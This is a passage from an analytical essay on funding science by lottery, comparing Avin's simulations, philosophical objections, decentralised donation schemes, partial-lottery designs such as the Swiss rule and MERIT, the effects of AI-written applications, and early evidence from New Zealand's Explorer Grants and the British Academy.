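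For the most novel proposals, peer review could come close to Avin's rule even if reviewers know something about them. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and a conventional proposal has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The novelty penalty that Boudreau and colleagues estimated, about one standard deviation, would cut a highly novel proposal's chance to about 3 per cent. Under *best_visible* its chance would be zero, and under a pure lottery it would stay at 20 per cent. Disagreement among reviewers therefore adds luck without giving very unfamiliar ideas much chance, because the penalty applies whichever reviewers they get.

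Whether reviewers know a little or nothing about unfamiliar proposals matters most when a funder sets aside money for risky research. The reviewers in Avin's model can't help allocate that money. But if real reviewers can judge even slightly which unfamiliar proposals are better, a funder could ask them to compare those proposals only with each other. A penalty that applied equally to all unfamiliar proposals would then not affect the ranking, and even weak information would make the choice better than a random draw.

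## Are there better ways to fund unfamiliar ideas than drawing lots?

Avin's simulations show that a lottery can beat *best_visible*, his stand-in for peer review, but not that a lottery is the best way to explore, because none of the rules he compared it with chooses a project for what the funder would learn from it. Even *triage* chooses among the unfamiliar projects at random, and a pure lottery funds unfamiliar projects only because most of the candidates are unfamiliar.

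### Exploring on purpose

A funder deliberately seeking unfamiliar ideas would consider where people are already working, which Avin's rules largely leave out. The simplest way to do this would be to give some of the grants to the proposals furthest from any past or present project.

By a rough calculation, picking the most remote proposals would double what a random newcomer reveals, but improve on *triage* by only about 30 per cent. Suppose reviewers can judge half of the surface and past projects are scattered at random. A newcomer drawn from the whole pool then reveals 10.5 new points on average, half of the 21 in a circle. A newcomer drawn only from those out of view, as under *triage*, reveals about 16. Roughly one newcomer in ten is far enough from all earlier work to reveal the full 21.

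Another deliberate rule would add a bonus to each project's estimated value for every new point it would reveal. In the invented funding round used earlier to compare the rules, the second grant could go to a familiar project worth 5 or to an unfamiliar one worth 3.67 on average. If the familiar project reveals five new points and the unfamiliar one reveals 20, the funder should choose the unfamiliar one if each new point is worth more than about 0.09 (the 1.33 difference in value divided by the 15 extra points). The bonus should also shrink towards the end of a simulation, when little time remains to exploit a new hill, whereas a lottery explores as much in year 49 as in year 1.

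A funder could also use everything its reviewers know but refuse to fund two people on the same hill. Crowding probably explains why even *best* lost its lead over the lottery, so this rule might do well without randomness. Avin tested none of these rules. He mentions that a funder might favour diversity but doubts that a real scheme could measure it.

That is a serious difficulty for a real funder, because Alexander and colleagues raised doubts about measuring distances between projects. Boudreau and colleagues' novelty score is a possible start. A librarian assigned the keywords, so applicants could not pick their own, but those who knew about the score could still write unusual combinations of topics into their proposals. A pure lottery needs no such measure, while *triage* needs a crude one because the funder has to know which proposals its reviewers can't judge, though it could ask the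 reviewers.

Diversity is easier to measure inside the simulation, where the program can calculate every distance exactly. Avin has published his source code, so anyone could add a strategy that deliberately funds unfamiliar ideas and compare it with *triage*. Funders would have a reason to try measuring diversity if the new strategy did much better, but little reason if it did only slightly better.

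Expert committees may find it hard to explore unfamiliar ideas even when they mean to. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham, cites the US National Academies' 2018 strategy for research on planets outside the solar system as an example. The strategy names "expect the unexpected" as a general principle on page 10, but Vickers complains that its decisions over the next 150 pages rest on what scientists expect to find.

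### Are isolated projects rare?

In *Should we fund research randomly?*, Bedessem (2019) argues that supporters of lotteries exaggerate how much research no one can judge. He sets aside complaints about favouritism and distinguishes two arguments for lotteries that concern research itself. The "exploration" argument, which he attributes to Avin, is that reviewers can't assess projects whose methods or goals are too new. The "equally-good" argument is that many projects look equally valuable given current knowledge, so a funder has no reason to prefer one to another.

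Bedessem answers both with an idea from another philosopher, Hasok Chang. In Chang's account, scientists pursue aims nested inside larger aims. A chemist strikes a match to light a burner, lights the burner to run an experiment, and runs the experiment to find a new therapy. Chang calls such a network of aims a system of practice. One activity can belong to several systems. A technique for isolating the proteins that a virus needs to copy itself might also help people looking for an antibiotic. For Bedessem, a project's interest depends on how many such links it has, both within science and to needs outside it.

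His main case is the work that Beadle and Tatum published in 1941 on the mould *Neurospora*. They wanted to know whether genes were enzymes or controlled how enzymes worked, so they grew the mould on media that lacked particular nutrients. They chose to leave out vitamins that mattered to agriculture and food companies. The experiments therefore addressed a theoretical question and helped people who needed to measure vitamins in food.

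If most projects have links like these, few are so isolated that nobody can estimate their interest. A funder that took all the links into account could also, in theory, tell apart projects that seem equally good. Bedessem concludes that a lottery is a "last resort solution" that abolishes the judgment of projects when that judgment could be improved.

The case of Beadle and Tatum is weak evidence for this. They chose their vitamins to create the link, so they could see it in advance. Bedessem also picked the case knowing how it ended, as Gillies did with Semmelweis, and a single success can't show how many projects are well connected.

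A defender of lotteries can also reply that the exploration argument only needs projects to lie further from existing work than reviewers can judge, not to be isolated from it. Every project on Avin's map has neighbours, and one three steps from existing work still shares some of its content. In Avin's terms, Bedessem is claiming that the vision range is longer than it looks, because a project that seems remote to one panel may be close to work in another field. But *triage* kept its advantage in Avin's simulations when the vision range was four or five steps, so even if Bedessem is right about the links between projects, a funder might still do well to allocate part of its budget by lottery.

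Links do not guarantee good judgment either, as biologists' early doubts about DNA showed.

A defender of lotteries can accept Bedessem's theoretical objection to the argument that competing proposals are equally good. Bedessem distinguishes the claim that no method could ever beat chance from the claim that none does in practice. He uses his argument from systems of practice against the first claim, but funders have to deal with the second. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues point out in *Alternative Models of Research Funding* that NIH reviewers' scores predict least in the range where agencies typically draw the funding line. If finding the difference between two proposals costs more than the difference is worth, a funder can sensibly draw lots even though one of them is better.

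### Links that appear later

A deeper problem with Bedessem's argument is that some links become visible only after the research. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, gives the example of blackbody radiation, which an ideal absorber gives off because of its temperature. Work on it counted as research on quantum mechanics in 1910, and today it also counts as research on the greenhouse effect. Even a panel that carefully counted such a project's links in 1910 would have missed the one to climate change.

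Shaw draws on Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher famous for denying that science follows any fixed method. Shaw challenges the assumption that we can predict with reasonable accuracy what future research will find, and calls it the "projection postulate". A funder that starts from a goal, such as curing a disease, relies on this assumption when it decides which projects will achieve that goal.

Shaw takes two arguments from Feyerabend, one of them about time. Even if a funder could tell that theory A will produce more of value than theory B over the next ten years, B might be worth far more in 50 years, and nobody can estimate the chance of that. Scientists have often revived ideas that their predecessors had dismissed, such as the motion of the Earth, which Ptolemy called "entirely ridiculous". So the forecast is a good reason to fund A only if somebody needs the result within ten years.

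The other argument is that forecasts tend to be circular. To predict what a project will find, a funder has to rely on accepted methods, expert opinion or background knowledge. But scientists often discover that accepted knowledge is wrong by developing a rival to it. A funder that uses accepted knowledge to turn down its rivals also protects that knowledge from being tested. Shaw admits, however, that inside an established research programme, whose members share methods and assumptions, people can predict the next small advance fairly well.

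Shaw therefore suggests treating new and established work differently. Reviewers would remove only the cranks, and every other new project would have an equal chance in a lottery. Established programmes would have their own funding, partly through ordinary peer review, because a lottery rarely supports the same work for long. With a success rate of 20 per cent, a project would have a 0.8 per cent chance of winning three grants in a row. Lasting support matters to a follower of Feyerabend, who wanted scientists both to invent theories that clash with accepted ones and to persist with theories that are in trouble.

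The evidence on reviewers' accuracy does little to refute Shaw's doubts, which are mainly about the long run. Wang found that choosing among rejected papers by reviewers' average scores worked better than a lottery, but measured citations over only two years.

Unpredictability less clearly favours lotteries in particular. A funder without a forecast could draw lots, but it could also divide the money equally, as in baseline funding. Or it could seek out proposals that contradict accepted theories, which seems closer to Feyerabend's advice than giving everyone the same chance. A funder may also be able to make surprises more likely without knowing what they will be. Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, propose conditions that favour unexpected results and dispute the common assumption that purely curiosity-driven research produces the most.

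### Letting scientists fund each other

Bedessem also uses systems of practice to argue against ordinary peer review. A small panel from one discipline tends to miss a project's links to other disciplines, so he wants far more people to take part in deciding. One of his starting points is a scheme by Johan Bollen, an informatics researcher at Indiana University, and four co-authors. Bollen (2014) announced it to a mailing list in *new paper about alternative science funding system*, quoting their description of a "highly decentralized funding model" inspired by the mathematics of internet search.

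Bollen, Crandall and colleagues, in *An efficient system to fund science*, set out the rules. Every qualified scientist receives the same base sum, B, each year. Everyone must then give a fixed share, F, of everything they received, including donations, to other scientists of their choice. In any year, scientist i therefore has

Aᵢ = B + donations received from the previous year

and gives away F × Aᵢ. Nobody writes or reviews proposals.

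Take four scientists, a base of $60,000 and a share of one half. Ana, Chloe and Dev give all their donations to Ben, and Ben splits his equally between Ana and Chloe. After some years the amounts settle at these levels, in thousands of dollars:

| Scientist | Base | Donations received | Total | Gives away | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60 | 140 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Ana | 60 | 50 | 110 | 55 | 55 |
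| Chloe | 60 | 50 | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| Dev | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Together they keep $240,000 a year, the same amount the funder pays in, and donate another $240,000 to one another. Ben, the most popular, also has the most influence, since he directs $100,000 of those donations.

Nobody else values Dev's work, but Dev still keeps (1 − F) × B, or $30,000, every year without applying for anything. The scheme therefore includes a form of baseline funding, and the funder can adjust its size. Scheffer and Bollen point out in *Skip the Agenda Building* that setting F at only 5 per cent would make funding highly equal. Dev would then keep $57,000.

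Dev also needs only one supporter. If Ben sent Dev a fifth of his donations, Dev's total would rise to $80,000 the following year, whatever Ana and Chloe thought. Like a golden ticket, this depends on one supporter knowing something that others have missed. But the people most likely to understand an unusual project are its author's collaborators and close colleagues, and to prevent favouritism, the scheme would forbid them to donate to that author.

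To test the idea, Bollen and colleagues simulated donations from 867,872 authors, assuming that each would give money to the people they had cited over the previous five years. With a donated share of about one half, the simulated funding was distributed about as unequally as real grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation. The match was much poorer for individuals. Among the 65,610 scientists found in both data sets, the correlation between simulated and real funding was 0.27, so one explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. Bollen and colleagues present the similar level of inequality as a minimum standard for a new system. It does not show whether donors would support unfamiliar work, and citations are a poor guide to that because people cite work that is already known.

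The scheme would save a great deal of time, but Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* that it could encourage "salesmanship" at the expense of thoughtfulness. A trial would show how serious this problem is. Kleis (2016) reported in *Research funding may be allocated differently* that a Dutch minister had adopted a parliamentary motion to try new ways of allocating grants, with this scheme as a possible model. Three years later, Bollen and his co-authors still wrote that a Dutch trial might happen soon.

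### Voting for projects

Bedessem supports decentralisation in principle but objects to this version of it. Because scientists would fund people rather than projects, he expects fame, friendship and past success to count for even more than they do with a panel. Popularity is also a bad guide to how much money someone's work requires. He suggests that each participant instead list the projects they would fund within the total budget, and that the funder support those on the most lists. Participants could include members of the public as well as scientists.

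For unfamiliar ideas, a vote could be worse than peer review. If 1,000 people vote, a project that 300 of them find mildly useful will beat one that 30 understand and consider the most important in the field. The vote measures how many people see a use for a project, which is what Bedessem means by interest, but significance in Avin's sense depends on how much the result is worth. Bedessem concedes that "some rare subjects could disappear" if they fail to show their value to other systems of practice.

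Funders might do better by choosing projects that get more support than voters expected. The essay *advancing science by designing for surprise* describes a study of questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The researchers asked people for their own answer and for what they expected others to say. The correct answer tended to be more popular than people had predicted, because those who knew it also knew that most others would be wrong. It is doubtful whether this would work for research, since some people in the study already knew the answer, and those voting on research projects may not.

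Real funders are trying a more modest kind of decentralisation called distributed peer review, in which applicants to a scheme review each other's proposals. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, plans to use the method more widely after it more than halved review time in a trial, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver*. The method spreads the work of reviewing, but it would widen the range of expertise only if the applicants came from many fields.

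### Which objections reach the model?

Avin's model doesn't include a strategy that explores deliberately. His results still hold, but a funder can conclude from them only that exploring beats not exploring, not that chance is the best way to explore. Avin himself says that nobody should use a single idealised model to shape policy directly.

Bedessem's argument about links goes further by challenging two of the model's assumptions, that the vision range is short and that a major discovery creates a new hill at a random place. If discoveries mostly raise the value of work connected to them, more of the new hills will appear where some expert could recognise them, and a lottery will lose part of its advantage. Lengthening the vision range tests the argument only roughly, because a two-dimensional map of one topic cannot represent links to other fields.

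Shaw's argument for lotteries also challenges the landscape model. Shaw objects that Weisberg and Muldoon assume all the scientists in their landscape share one framework. If they don't, there is no single surface for them to explore. Avin lets the surface change but keeps this assumption, so anyone who fully accepts Shaw's case for lotteries has to give up some of the support that Avin's simulations provide.

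The model doesn't include self-promotion, favouritism or the time spent on proposals, so objections about them apply only to the policy, as does Bedessem's objection that a lottery can't detect which research society needs. Avin responds by restricting lotteries to basic research, but funders will struggle to tell where basic research ends if theoretical and practical aims are as hard to separate as they were for Beadle and Tatum.

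Decentralising judgment by having all researchers vote would add no information to Avin's model, because reviewers under *best_visible* already know everything that past and present researchers have learned. Donations could still help by guaranteeing everyone some money, and by spreading researchers over more hills if donors disagreed about which were best. In real science, no panel knows everything its field knows, so asking more people might also improve the judgments.

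## Where in the selection process should chance enter?

A funder that uses chance still has to choose which proposals enter the draw. In Avin's simulations, lotteries succeed because they fund projects that reviewers cannot judge. But most funders that hold lotteries draw only among projects their reviewers have already approved.

In the simplest design, which Gillies proposed, every competent application has the same chance. Funders rarely randomise this completely, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. They usually hold a partial lottery instead, in which reviewers remove proposals below a quality threshold and the funder draws among the rest. In a common variant, the funder gives grants outright to the top group and draws only among the middle group.

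A funder can also hold the lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes a German programme for new ideas in higher education. In 2024 the programme received 6,033 entries of at most 1,500 characters each. The funder drew 500 applicants at random, who could then write a full proposal, and reviewers chose 152 winners.

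### Drawing where reviewers disagree

In *Focal randomisation*, Brezis (2007) proposed that a funder should support the projects all its reviewers rank at the top, reject those they all rank at the bottom, and choose among the rest by lottery. Brezis distinguishes innovations, which apply a known technology, from inventions, whose consequences nobody can foresee. Reviewers can value innovations if they take enough time, but they tend to undervalue inventions. A few imaginative reviewers will see an invention's promise, so disagreement among reviewers may be a sign that a project is an invention.

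The support for focal randomisation comes from hypothetical examples. In the most general one, three reviewers rank ten projects and the funder can afford four. Choosing by average score gives a total value of 675. Focal randomisation funds the three projects that every reviewer ranks in the top four, then awards the fourth grant by lot among three projects worth 140, 170 and 310. The expected total is 742. The project worth 310 is an invention that one reviewer ranked third and another ranked last.

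The result depends on which projects enter the draw. No reviewer put the project worth 170 in the top four, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude it and the total would rise to 760. If all seven remaining projects entered, the total would fall to 672, slightly below ordinary peer review. The invention also needs its one supporter, since all three reviewers would have left it out of their top four if the third had resembled the other two. A very novel project may have no such supporter, which is also a problem with golden tickets.

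Some funders already use unanimous rejection to save work. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how La Caixa, a Spanish funder, has a language model score all its proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick look. If both experts also consider a proposal weak, it gets no full review.

### Drawing where the ranking is uncertain

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, treat each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness or leniency, and random error. From this they estimate how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others, and calculate its expected rank:

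expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good

A proposal that is 90 per cent likely to be better than each of its two rivals has an expected rank of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 1.2. The funder draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It then surrounds each expected rank with a range that has a 50 per cent probability of containing the true rank. Proposals whose range crosses the line enter the draw, and the funder accepts or rejects the others outright.

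Heyard and colleagues tried this on 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in 2020, with 32 fellowships available. Three panels would have needed no draw. In each of the other two, a lottery would have picked two of four proposals, so chance would have decided only four of the 32 fellowships. A wider range, such as 95 per cent, would have put more proposals into the draw. They call the 50 per cent figure a political choice to keep the draws small, because lotteries are controversial.

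Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object that uncertainty of this kind doesn't justify a draw. If the funder trusts its statistical model, it can do at least as well on average by choosing the proposals with the highest estimated values. Suppose two proposals have estimated values of 6 and 5.9. An even draw between them has an expected value of 5.95, which is less than 6, however uncertain both estimates are.

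They argue that chance is useful when a funder can give a range for each proposal's quality but can't say how likely the values within it are. The funder then knows that one proposal is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. From this they derive ex post validity, the condition that a funder must never support a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. A threshold draw can break it, because a proposal that barely passes has the same chance as an outstanding one.

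Their method, MERIT, meets this condition and also protects the funder against the worst case. For a funder with k grants to award, MERIT sets each proposal's chance to maximise the expected number of winners that truly belong in the top k, under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow. There are too many possible rankings to check one by one, so the program starts with provisional chances, finds the rankings under which they do badly, adjusts the chances to allow for those rankings, and repeats until no ranking makes the result worse. It then moves any remaining chance from clearly worse proposals to clearly better ones. Even with more than 10,000 proposals, this took less than five minutes on a laptop.

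### Four proposals and two grants

An invented example shows how the designs differ. Two reviewers each score four proposals out of 100, and the funder can support two. Each proposal's range runs from its lower score to its higher one.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 70–90 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40–80 |
| C | 65 | 35 | 50 | 35–65 |
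| D | 50 | 20 | 35 | 20–50 |

A is clearly better than C and D, but every other pair of ranges overlaps. Only B could be better than A, so A must be one of the best two. The other could be B, C or D.

The next table shows each proposal's chance of a grant. The threshold draw uses an average of 45 as the pass mark. Focal randomisation treats each reviewer's top two as the proposals that reviewer would fund. The Swiss rule uses the ranges above instead of estimated ranks. The last column shows how many of the true best two the funder can expect to support in the worst case.

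| Design | A | B | C | D | Chance that C or D wins and A loses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest averages | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw among all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Threshold draw | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Focal randomisation | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swiss rule | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MERIT | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 1.33 |

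In the threshold draw, B and C win together one time in three. The funder then rejects A, although both reviewers scored A higher than either scored C. MERIT avoids this and has the best worst case, but it gives D the same chance as B, even though neither reviewer had D in the top two. This is because MERIT depends only on whether ranges overlap, not on the averages.

Under MERIT, adding a grant can also lower a proposal's chance of funding, which would be hard to explain to applicants. If the funder could afford only one grant, A and B would each have a 50 per cent chance, but with two grants B's chance falls to 33 per cent. The Swiss rule has the same flaw. When Goldberg and colleagues applied it to real Swiss scores, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to about 52 per cent.

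A tiny difference in scores can also matter a great deal. With a pass mark of 45, a proposal averaging 44 has no chance, while one averaging 45 has as good a chance as any other in the lottery. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under the Swiss rule or MERIT. They propose making the chance of funding rise steadily with the average score until it reaches 100 per cent. In the example, if ten extra points on the average added 25 percentage points to a proposal's chance, A would be certain of a grant, B would have a 62.5 per cent chance, C 37.5 per cent and D none.

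### Drawing among approved projects or unknown ones

All these designs except the draw among everyone depend on reviewers' scores. In Avin's model, reviewers can't score a project outside their vision range, so a threshold draw that excluded unscored projects couldn't fund distant ones. It might still reduce crowding by spreading researchers over more of the familiar hills. Avin's *triage* instead uses chance only for the projects its reviewers can't judge.

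Real reviewers do score unfamiliar proposals, but they mark them down. The table below shows the effect of the novelty penalty used earlier, one standard deviation on a bell curve of scores, under several designs.

| Design | Chance for a conventional proposal | Chance for a highly novel proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Fund the top 15%, draw half of the next 10% | 20% | 3.4% |
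| Draw half of the top 40% | 20% | 5.3% |
| Draw a quarter of the top 80% | 20% | 10.9% |
| Draw among all | 20% | 20% |

A narrow draw around the funding line, as in the Swiss method, barely improves the chances of unfamiliar ideas. Screening out only the worst fifth of conventional proposals more than triples a novel proposal's chance, though it remains about half that of a conventional one. *Triage* would do much more. If a fifth of the applications were highly novel and the funder could identify them, awarding half the grants by lottery among them would give each a 50 per cent chance.

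Focal randomisation falls between these designs. In Brezis's simplest example, reviewers can recognise inventions but can't judge their value, and the funder draws one by lot from a separate pool, much as in *triage*. In the more general version, the draw includes only projects that divide the reviewers, so an unfamiliar project that they all dislike is excluded.

In Harnagel's simulations, a lottery with some screening did about as well as perfect selection. This is compatible with the earlier result if the screening lets most unfamiliar projects through. A funder could check whether its own screening does this by using its records to compare how novel the proposals are before and after screening.

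Funders have other reasons to draw lots among approved proposals. Goldberg and colleagues quote Britain's Metascience Unit, which says panellists can "agree to disagree" about similar proposals near the funding line instead of spending time separating them. A draw also removes reviewers' biases from the final choice. But as Luebber and colleagues point out, it can't correct bias in the earlier review or in who decides to apply.

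Drawing before review would not help unfamiliar ideas either. In the table's example, a novel proposal has the same 5.3 per cent chance of funding whether the funder draws half the applications and then picks the top 40 per cent of those, or picks the top 40 per cent first and then draws half of them. Drawing first saves applicants work, because those who lose the draw never write a full proposal.

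### The cost of competing

Applicants can do most of the work in a funding round. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, argue that a lottery would appreciably reduce this work even if it still required full proposals, because people put less effort into competing for a chance at a grant than for the grant itself.

In their model, each researcher has an idea of value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. Writing uses time that could have gone into research, but a strong proposal takes less work if the idea is good, so the funder can use proposals to find the best ideas. The researcher chooses the strength that maximises

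(v + v₀) × chance of winning − (1 − k) × cost of writing

Here v₀ is the private benefit of a grant, such as prestige or promotion, and k is the share of the writing cost that the researcher recovers because writing sharpens the idea.

Suppose 45 per cent of proposals qualify for a lottery and 15 per cent win. Qualifying is worth a third as much as a guaranteed grant, so each researcher puts in a third as much effort. But three researchers qualify for every grant, so the total effort per grant is the same as in a competition that funds the top 45 per cent. Gross and Bergstrom's main result is that a lottery's efficiency depends on the share of proposals that qualify, regardless of how many the funder can afford.

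The next table applies their equations to their example, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and the best are the rarest. For simplicity, it assumes that reviewers judge proposals perfectly and researchers get no private benefit from a grant.

| Average per grant | Competition, 45% funded | Competition, 15% funded | Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
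| Research lost to writing | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

When there is money for 15 per cent of the proposals, the lottery funds weaker projects than the competition but has a greater net benefit for science. Private benefits make a competition worse, because researchers work harder on their proposals without changing which ones win. If these benefits are large and grants are scarce, the competition can prevent more research than it funds.

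This argument concerns applicants' effort, not exploration, and it supports a different design, in which the funder removes low-value projects and then draws among all the good ones. The small draws in the Swiss method would save applicants little effort, because nearly all the fellowships still go to the best-ranked proposals.

Two cases support the prediction that applicants' effort depends more on the prize and the competition for it than on the application form, though Gross and Bergstrom call them anecdotes. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced short preliminary proposals, partly to reduce applicants' workload, which hardly fell. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them.

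The comparison also depends on how much better the best ideas are than the rest. In the example above, the best idea is worth only four times as much as the worst. Suppose instead that value follows a power law, with the least valuable idea worth 1 and the share of ideas worth more than v proportional to 1/v³. The same equations then give a net gain per grant of 1.41 for the competition and 0.98 for the lottery. Competing is worth the effort in this case if reviewers can identify the best ideas, but real reviewers rank strong proposals only slightly better than chance, so much of the advantage would disappear.

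### How applicants respond

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) reviews economic research on how a draw changes who applies. In one model, researchers know their own merit and apply only if their chance of winning justifies the effort. If a grant is worth ten times the effort of applying, people apply when their chance is above 10 per cent. Under a strict ranking, weak researchers expect to lose and stay away. A draw improves their chances, so more of them apply and the average quality of applicants falls. Gross and Bergstrom do not model how a draw might change the ideas people propose, while Gillies hopes it would make applicants bolder.

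In another model that Carnehl and colleagues describe, a funder with one grant asks applicants to state their own merit and can check a claim only through a costly review. If applicants look alike beforehand, the best rule is to set a threshold, check the highest claim above it, and hold a lottery only if nobody claims to be above it. The lottery therefore chooses among applicants who don't stand out, unlike a threshold draw, which chooses among those who do. The more a review costs, the more often the funder should use the lottery.

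Chance is less useful when applicants can improve their projects in response to the rules. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model in which, under certain conditions, a funder does best by setting a fixed standard higher than it needs, because researchers just below the standard will work to reach it. This applies to effort that improves the research. Effort that only makes a proposal look better is wasted, and language models have made proposals much easier to polish.

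### Applications written with AI

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, using AI to halve the effort of writing a given proposal does not by itself save any effort, because researchers write stronger proposals until they are working as hard as before. AI would do more harm if it made a strong proposal just as easy to write about a poor idea as about a good one. The net gain per grant in the example would then fall from 0.18 to 0.10 for the competition and from 0.28 to 0.17 for the lottery. The lottery would still have the higher net gain, but both designs would become much less efficient.

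*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) predicts that applicants will compete to produce ever more polished proposals that reveal less about the research. The best evidence for this comes from the job market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers on a freelancing website valued customised applications highly before language models became available, but not afterwards. They then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Grant reviewers also see publication records, so the effect on grants could be smaller.

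*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) shows, in a theoretical model of hiring, that employers acting in their own interest can impose large burdens on applicants even when the reports they ask for no longer improve selection. The same may be true of grant applications, which strengthens the case for asking applicants to write less. But reviewers in a threshold draw must still tell good proposals from bad, and many more people may enter if proposals are short and easy to write. A funder might then have to screen applicants by their past work, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

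Funders could also save effort without using chance. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates a different review process for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that received 30,709 papers in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2021. An AI check removes papers that are not ready, authors rank short summaries of one another's papers, and only the finalists get full reviews. In the simulation, this process cut expert time from 6 to 3.4 hours per paper and selected better papers. But nobody has measured how accurately people would rank the summaries. The model also counts any taste that all readers share as quality, so it can't show whether unfamiliar work would do better.

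AI may also be making proposals more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated AI use from the wording of grant abstracts, including unfunded proposals from two American universities. Researchers' projects were closer to work the agency had funded the year before when they used more AI than when they used less. In a distinctiveness ranking out of 100, high AI use was associated with a position about 4 places lower than low use among NIH awards, and about 5 places lower among National Science Foundation awards. High use was also associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but there was no significant link at the National Science Foundation.

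These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more on their conventional projects. But wording alone does not explain the result. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' measured distinctiveness barely changed, so the ideas probably differed. If AI is drawing applicants towards recently funded topics, even a lottery open to everyone will fund fewer unfamiliar projects, because fewer people will propose them.

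## What have real grant lotteries shown?

Supporters claim that grant lotteries make funding fairer and cheaper, that applicants will accept them, that the funded research will be at least as good, and that more unfamiliar ideas will get money. Four funders in particular have run lotteries long enough to test some of these claims. All four have reviewers screen proposals before the draw, so none tests the pure lottery in Avin's model.

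### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to award research grants by lottery. It uses the lottery for its Explorer Grants, which fund health research that could change a field but is too untested for the council's other schemes. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 for up to two years, and together they make up about 2 per cent of the council's spending.

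Three panel members read each six-page application without knowing who wrote it. Each member votes yes or no on whether the project is viable and potentially transformative. A project that is only the next step in existing research does not count as transformative. Projects with at least two yes votes enter the draw. A spreadsheet gives each one a random number, and the council funds them in that order until the money runs out.

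Most of the selection happens before the draw. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, report that between 2013 and 2019 the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications. The council then funded 56 of the remaining 86. In 2016 and 2018 it could afford every project that passed, so the draw did not affect which projects were funded.

A lottery picks winners by chance, so comparing them with the losers shows how a grant affects a researcher. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39). For citations the ratio was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). A grant might therefore have cut publications by a third or raised them by almost two-fifths.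 Philip Clarke, one of the investigators, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but the study was an important proof of concept.

The trial compared researchers with and without a grant, so even a clear result would not have shown whether a lottery chooses well. Testing that would require comparing projects chosen by lot with projects that a panel chose from the same pool. The trial is still relevant, because if grants hardly change what researchers produce, how a funder picks the winners matters less.

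The scheme has produced better evidence about whether applicants accept random selection. Liu and colleagues invited 325 applicants to take a survey, and 126 replied. Of these, 63 per cent thought random selection was acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent did not. For other grants, 40 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against.

Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 18 of the 23 winners who replied approved of the lottery, compared with 21 of the 48 respondents whom the panels had rejected. Winners were much more likely to reply, so weighting each group by its true size lowers approval among these earlier applicants from 55 to about 50 per cent. Applicants from 2019 answered before they knew their results, and 37 of 50 approved.

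The lottery did not save applicants much time. Three-quarters said it made no difference to how long they spent on their proposals, 16 per cent said they spent less time and 5 per cent said they spent more. This is only weak evidence against Gross and Bergstrom's prediction that people work less hard for a chance at a grant than for the grant itself. Applicants still had good reason to work hard on impressing the panel, because almost four in five applications failed to pass it and 65 per cent of those that passed won a grant.

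Gillies hoped a lottery would make applicants bolder. In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents said the lottery had not affected how they approached or wrote their proposals. The other answers don't show whether anyone proposed a riskier project. A scheme that asks for transformative research may also attract bold applicants with or without a lottery.

### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery since 2022. Each grant is worth up to £10,000 and lasts up to two years. Fellows of the Academy check each application against a quality threshold, and the applications that pass enter the draw.

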